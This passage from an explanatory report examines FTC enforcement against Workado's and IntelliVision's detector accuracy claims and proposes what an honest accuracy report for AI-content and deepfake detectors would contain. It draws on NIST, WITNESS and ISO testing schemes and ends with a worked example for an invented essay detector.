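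These records are for the FTC, not for customers. The FTC's earlier *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a settlement that required Workado to post a statement of the supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The order the FTC later issued has no such requirement, though one of its definitions still refers to a "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". The FTC's published documents don't explain the difference.

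Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to go further and require Workado to submit its detector to independent testing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also wanted the company to disclose the tool's effectiveness on its website. The FTC declined both requests, replying that the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep evidence were adequate, and that the evidence could include independent testing.

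The order includes no fine or refunds. Workado had to email its subscribers that, according to the FTC, the company lacked proof for the 98 percent claim. The email, whose wording the FTC prescribed, ends with the hope that customers will use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing". Workado could be fined up to $53,088 for each future violation. The advertisements had been gone for ten months when the FTC announced the case in April 2025.

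### IntelliVision's anti-spoofing claim

The FTC had already acted against a claim about liveness detection. IntelliVision, a company in San Jose, California, sold facial recognition software for home security systems and smart home touch panels, which let residents in by scanning their faces. The company claimed on its website that nobody could trick its anti-spoofing technology with a photo or a video.

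No test could fully support a claim that photos and videos never fool a system, because that would mean an APCER of exactly zero for those attacks. Many algorithms in NIST's 2023 test often missed them. The FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision alleges that the company's testing was insufficient to support its unqualified claim, and that the company had not checked how the technology performed across demographic groups.

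The FTC had better evidence against another of IntelliVision's claims, that its face matching was among the most accurate on the market. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST, which publishes results under developers' names. In December 2023 they were not among the top 100 for one of the main error rates, the share of genuine matches that the software failed to recognise. The FTC could therefore allege that this claim was false, whereas on spoofing it pointed to a lack of adequate testing. The accuracy claim would have been harder to disprove if NIST had published its results under code names, as Homeland Security does.

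The commissioners approved the final order 5–0, and Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) dates the announcement to January 14. The FTC's *Decision and Order* for IntelliVision accepts only testing as support for a claim, so it is stricter in that respect than Workado's order, which also accepts other expert evidence.

| | IntelliVision | Workado |
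|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Accuracy, bias and spoof detection in facial recognition | Effectiveness at detecting AI-made or AI-altered content |
| Support required | Competent and reliable testing | Competent and reliable evidence, including tests and studies |
| Test data to document | Source and number of images and of people; changes to lighting or angle | Sources and mix of classes; separation from training data; fit with expected use |
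| Unfavourable results | Must keep them | Must keep them |
| Test results customers must receive | None | None |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $51,744 | $53,088 |

IntelliVision has to record how many different people appear in its tests. A thousand attacks with photos of ten people are weaker evidence than a thousand with photos of a thousand people. Its training data had a similar weakness. The company claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

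Both orders bind only the company named, but the law against deceptive advertising applies to every vendor that sells in the United States. It holds vendors responsible for the figures they advertise but not for those they leave out. A company that knows its detector wrongly flags 5 percent of human essays takes a legal risk if it advertises 99 percent accuracy, but much less if it calls the product "trusted by schools" and gives no figure. Enforcement of this kind may therefore lead cautious vendors to publish less.

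Recent legislation has dealt more with whether detection tools exist than with how often they fail. Gonzalez (2026), in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*, reported on a law that requires large AI companies to offer a detector for their own generators' output. The law applies to companies that make generators, so it does not require businesses that sell only detectors to publish error rates.

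## What an honest accuracy report would contain

The FTC's orders require two companies to keep records of their tests, but nobody has settled what detector vendors in general should tell their customers. *TRIED* (2026), by anlen and Wojciak of the human rights group WITNESS, calls for a standard factsheet modelled on the model cards that AI developers publish. About ten items on such a factsheet would prevent most of the misreadings that the tests so far have exposed.

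### Both error rates, with sample sizes

The report would begin with the false positive and false negative rates at the default threshold, and list the labels that count as a flag. Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes, and AUC can be high even when the threshold is badly placed.

A pilot study that NIST began in 2024 shows the threshold problem. Teams entered detectors to tell AI-written summaries of articles from human ones. In *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025) graded them partly by Brier score, the average squared gap between a detector's score and the right answer (0 for human, 1 for AI). One detector had an AUC of 0.968 on GPT-4's summaries, but its Brier score on the human summaries was 0.234, so it typically scored them about 0.48 (the square root of 0.234) instead of 0. Iyer and colleagues warn that reading such scores as probabilities,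 with a threshold of 0.5, would cause many false positives.

Each rate needs its sample size and confidence interval beside it, because no errors in 15 photographs and no errors in 15,000 both come out as "0 percent". The report should also count the people behind the items, since a detector that misjudges a writer once may do so again. Survey statisticians correct for this by shrinking the sample:

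effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of items per person and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same person's items. Suppose a vendor tests 3,000 essays, ten from each of 300 students, and ρ is 0.1. The effective sample is 3,000/1.9, or about 1,580 essays. If the detector flags none of them, the test supports a false positive rate below 0.19 percent, not the 0.1 percent that 3,000 independent essays would support.

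### Versions and generators

An accuracy report should give the product's version number and the test date, so that buyers don't apply an old result to a new product. It should also list the generators used in the test, mark those whose output the vendor trained on, and give separate miss rates for those and the rest.

A pooled catch rate can hide large differences between batches of AI text. In the third round of the NIST pilot, one detector had an AUC of 0.997 on seven batches of AI summaries from one team and 0.497 on two other batches from the same team. These figures are consistent with a detector that caught every summary in the seven batches and none in the other two, while wrongly flagging one of 180 human summaries. If so, and if the batches were the same size, its pooled catch rate would be 78 percent.

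Testers with a fixed budget have to choose between covering many generators and testing many items from each. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set from Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS that favours many generators. It has 250 images from each of 43 image generators but only ten videos from each of 27 video generators. A detector that caught all ten videos from a generator could still miss up to 26 percent of that generator's output, while catching all 250 images would put the miss rate below about 1.2 percent. Ten videos are enough to show that a detector cannot recognise a generator at all, but too few to support a published miss rate.

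### Kinds of content and groups of people

The report should break down its results by genre, language, length, media quality and group of people, because an average hides the conditions in which a detector fails. WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. Many of its cases involve difficulties that laboratory tests leave out. Its experts could not reach a verdict on a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war, because radio speech uses different frequencies from the recordings used to train their models. Loud music obscured the evidence in a clip attributed to Georgia's president. Darker skin and heavy compression made a video of a Ghanaian politician harder to analyze.

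Reporting a false positive rate for every combination of genre, length and language quickly requires an impractical number of texts. Five genres, four length bands and three languages make 60 combinations, and showing a rate below 0.1 percent in each would take about 180,000 human texts with no false positives. Reporting each dimension separately takes far fewer, because each text counts toward all three. With 15,000 texts spread evenly, every genre would have 3,000, every length band 3,750 and every language 5,000. The drawback is that a problem confined to one combination, such as short reviews in Urdu, may go unnoticed. A vendor that finds such a problem should report it with its sample size, much as the liveness standard singles out the worst species of attack.

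For deepfakes, a useful extra row would cover fakes that people took for real, since those are the files newsrooms most need help with. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) describes how to collect them. Three reviewers looked at each of 16,038 AI-generated videos, and all three labelled 1,080 of them real. Two more reviewers checked those 1,080, leaving 633 that all five had taken for real. Detectors ranked these fakes against matching real videos almost at random and caught few of them at a false positive rate of 5 percent. They did about as badly on a comparison set with the same mix of generators, so their failures were not limited to fakes that fool people.

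### Refusals and edited content

The report should count a detector's refusals to give a verdict and include those items in the total for every rate, so that vendors can't raise their accuracy by declining difficult files. Refusing is sometimes right, though. Roca and colleagues include real-world files that their experts labelled "inconsistent" because poor quality, compression or an unfamiliar language prevented a conclusion. Most testers drop such files. A report that kept them could show whether the detector also refuses or gives a confident verdict that the evidence doesn't support.

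Edited and AI-assisted content needs its own rows in the report and should not count toward either error rate. Dycke and colleagues define AI text by a number, the share of AI-written words at which a text starts to count as AI, and want testers to state it. A vendor could avoid choosing that number for its customers by reporting how often its detector gives each label to texts that a chatbot polished, translated or expanded. Each school could then judge the labels by its own rules. A report on an image detector would have separate rows for retouched and tampered photographs.

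### What a flag is worth and who measured it

Teachers and editors mostly want to know what share of flags are wrong, which depends on the base rate. The vendor cannot know each customer's base rate, but it can calculate the share of wrong flags at plausible rates such as 1, 10 and 30 percent. At low base rates, most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, so a cautious vendor would also calculate the share using the upper end of that rate's confidence interval.

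The report should state who ran the test, who paid for it, who chose the data and whether the vendor could have stopped publication. Different parties can fill these roles, as on the Podonos voice leaderboard.

An honest report should also include the number of versions the vendor tried. One team in the third round of the NIST pilot made 92 submissions. Suppose a team has 92 equally good versions of a detector, each with an actual false positive rate of 2 percent, and tests them all on 180 human texts. If their errors were independent, there would be a 91 percent chance that at least one version flagged none of the texts, and the team could advertise that one.

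Finally, the report should state when the detector will be retested and what event would prompt an earlier test, because a new generator can sharply raise its miss rate within weeks. anlen and Wojciak would go further and have developers remove tools from public access once they stop maintaining them.

### What existing schemes already require

The table compares the items with the liveness standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, WITNESS's TRIED (Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection) benchmark for detection tools, and NIST's text pilot.

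| Item | ISO/IEC 30107-3 | TRIED's six pillars | NIST text pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both error rates | Yes | No | Partly: separate scores for human and AI text |
| Sample sizes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Version and date | Version, in laboratories' letters | Latest updates | Date, but teams appear under codes |
| Results by generator | By species of attack | Types of manipulation covered | Yes, under codes |
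| Results by language, quality or group | No | Yes | No: summaries only |
| Edited content | No | Yes: labels beyond "real" and "fake" | No: wholly AI-written text only |
| Share of wrong flags | No | No | No |
| Who ran the test and chose the data | Laboratory named | Outside testers, effect of funding | Yes: NIST |
| Retesting | No | Yes, and retirement | Three rounds |

The liveness standard comes closest to an honest accuracy report in its treatment of error rates, and it defines separate rates for attempts that get no response from the system. But buyers need to ask for the full test report, because the letters vendors show them can leave out wrongful rejections. The standard also does not cover injected deepfakes. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the Department of Homeland Security is extending its tests of remote identity checks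 to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents.

TRIED's strengths are nearly the reverse. anlen and Wojciak built it from cases the Rapid Response Force analysed between March 2023 and April 2025, and from interviews with its experts and the fact-checkers they helped. Its pillars are performance on real-world media, clear explanation of results, accessibility, fairness, durability, and fit with other ways of verifying a file. The last pillar leads to comparing how well people do with the tool against how well the tool does alone, which an error-rate table leaves out. In one case, the Force's software wrongly flagged a recording of Ghana's president, and its human experts caught the mistake. But the pillars set no minimum catch rate or sample size, so two testers could apply them to the same product and disagree.

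In the NIST pilot, 11 teams entered detectors in the first round, eight in the second and six in the third. AUC scores generally rose each round, though the test texts changed each time. NIST scheduled the next text challenge for October 2026, with image and audio challenges to follow. The *2025 NIST GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Seo, Iyer and Lee, 2025) also requires detectors to predict how believable a lay reader would find each passage. These predictions could show whether a detector misses mainly clumsy texts or persuasive ones, which do more harm.

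Britain has the most ambitious plan for testing deepfake detectors. In February 2026, the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* announced a framework for testing all types of detectors against threats such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse. According to *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* (2026), the results will set new standards for industry. The government does not appear to have published a test method or any results yet, so it is not clear which items of an honest accuracy report the framework will cover.

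For a 2024 challenge, government officials and their partners assembled about two million real and synthetic items and received 17 submissions. *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public* says they concluded that data closer to real operations would have helped. They then built a reusable "gold standard" test set and a repeatable testing method. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the government said in December that there was no failsafe way to tell when AI had made something.

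### Proposals for audits

The most explicit call for audits is WITNESS's *Response to NIST's AI Standards "Zero Drafts" Pilot Project* (May 2025). It urges NIST to set minimum effectiveness requirements for detectors, and to make fairness audits and representative test data a condition of complying with its standards. A fairness audit would check whether a detector performs worse for some languages or demographic groups. WITNESS does not ask for an auditor to publish each product's false positive and false negative rates, and a vendor that never claimed to comply would not be audited. No one seems to have published a more specific proposal in 2026; anlen and Wojciak ask regulators for "clear accountability mechanisms" and standards bodies for minimum requirements, but leave the details open.

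A mandatory audit would be more useful than a voluntary one, because buyers could then treat a missing result as a bad one. The auditor would need to choose the test items itself and buy the product as an ordinary customer, so that the vendor could not supply a special version. Funding the auditor through a levy on all vendors would keep it from depending on the company whose product it is testing.

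### Cost, leaks, attackers and ageing

A claim of one error in 10,000 needs a very large test, which vendors may find too expensive. A small company can instead run a smaller test and advertise only the error rate it supports. Buyers could also share the cost of a common test, and WITNESS (2025) wants governments to provide long-term funding for maintaining detection tools.

Developers can train on published test sets, which is a more serious weakness. Roca and colleagues forbid this for their set but admit that they cannot prevent it, so they advise buyers not to use the set to evaluate commercial products. A sealed set, held only by the tester, solves this if the tester can run the software on its own machines, as NIST did with liveness algorithms. But most text and deepfake detectors run on the vendor's servers, so the vendor receives every item during the first test. The tester then has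 to use each item only once, or mix the items with ordinary customer uploads so that the vendor cannot pick them out.

Outsiders cannot check the labels in a sealed test set, and the tester could get some wrong. A rolling test makes the labels checkable by publishing each batch after use and replacing it with new material. Microsoft and its partners already refresh their public set, most recently in spring 2026. But when a score changes between batches, the detector may have changed or the new batch may be harder. Keeping part of the old set sealed and testing the detector on it again each time would help show which.

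Publishing only aggregate results removes most of the risk of helping attackers. A vendor can say that it tested 12 generators and missed 31 percent of the output from the one it detected least well, without naming that generator, and give the auditor the full list. anlen and Wojciak also see a danger in disclosing exact training data and methods, and recommend instead publishing which kinds of media a tool can handle.

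Live access to a detector helps attackers more than a table of error rates does. Zheng wrote a program that kept rewriting parts of a long document and checking its score until the "percent AI" figure reached a chosen target. With a target of 30 percent, the average across 50 documents was 30.5. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, therefore recommends giving only trusted partners access, limiting how many files they can check and withholding confidence scores. Without those scores, it is harder for a buyer to choose its own threshold. A vendor could compromise by offering two or three fixed settings and publishing the false-positive and false-negative rates for each.

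Accuracy figures go out of date quickly, which is a reason to publish short reports often. When a new generator appears and the detector stays the same, the vendor only has to measure misses. A sample of 300 texts from the new generator would be enough. If the detector missed 30 of them, the miss rate would be 10 percent, give or take about three points. A new version of the detector needs the full test again.

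### Rewriting "99 percent accurate"

Suppose an invented company sells EssayCheck, a text detector, to schools as "99 percent accurate". The table shows its results on 10,000 essays.

| Essays | Flagged | Passed | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by students | 30 | 5,880 | 90 | 6,000 |
| By six generators in its training data | 2,940 | 30 | 30 | 3,000 |
| By two newer generators | 680 | 300 | 20 | 1,000 |
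| All | 3,650 | 6,210 | 140 | 10,000 |

The company can get its figure by leaving out the two newer generators and every essay without a verdict. That leaves 8,880 essays, of which EssayCheck got 8,820 right, or 99.3 percent. On all 10,000 it got 9,500 right, or 95 percent, and even that figure would change with a different mix of essays. The company could publish this paragraph instead:

> EssayCheck 2.3 wrongly flags about one human-written essay in 200. In October 2026, a university laboratory tested the version on sale, at its default threshold, on English essays of 300 to 800 words. EssayCheck flagged 30 of 6,000 essays that students wrote before 2022, one per student (0.5 percent; 95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 0.7). The rate was 1.0 percent for 1,200 students writing in a second language (12 flags) and 0.4 percent for the other 4,800 (18 flags). EssayCheck missed 30 of 3,000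 essays by six generators we trained it on (1 percent) and 300 of 1,000 by two newer ones (30 percent). It missed 8 percent of essays from one of the newer generators and 52 percent from the other. It gave no verdict on 140 essays, which count in the totals. In a separate test, it flagged 420 of 1,000 student essays that a chatbot had polished. With the same mix of generators, about 5 percent of flags would be wrong if one essay in ten were AI-written, and about 35 percent would be wrong if one in a hundred were. We paid for the test. The laboratory chose the essays, tested only this version and did not need our approval to publish. The laboratory will retest by April 2027, or sooner if we change the default version or a major new generator appears.

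The company could shorten this on its homepage to "wrongly flags 1 human essay in 200; misses 1 in 100 from familiar AI models and 3 in 10 from newer ones". A school that checks 2,000 essays a term and estimates that about 20 are AI-written could work out from the paragraph that it should expect around 28 flags, about ten of them on essays that students wrote themselves.
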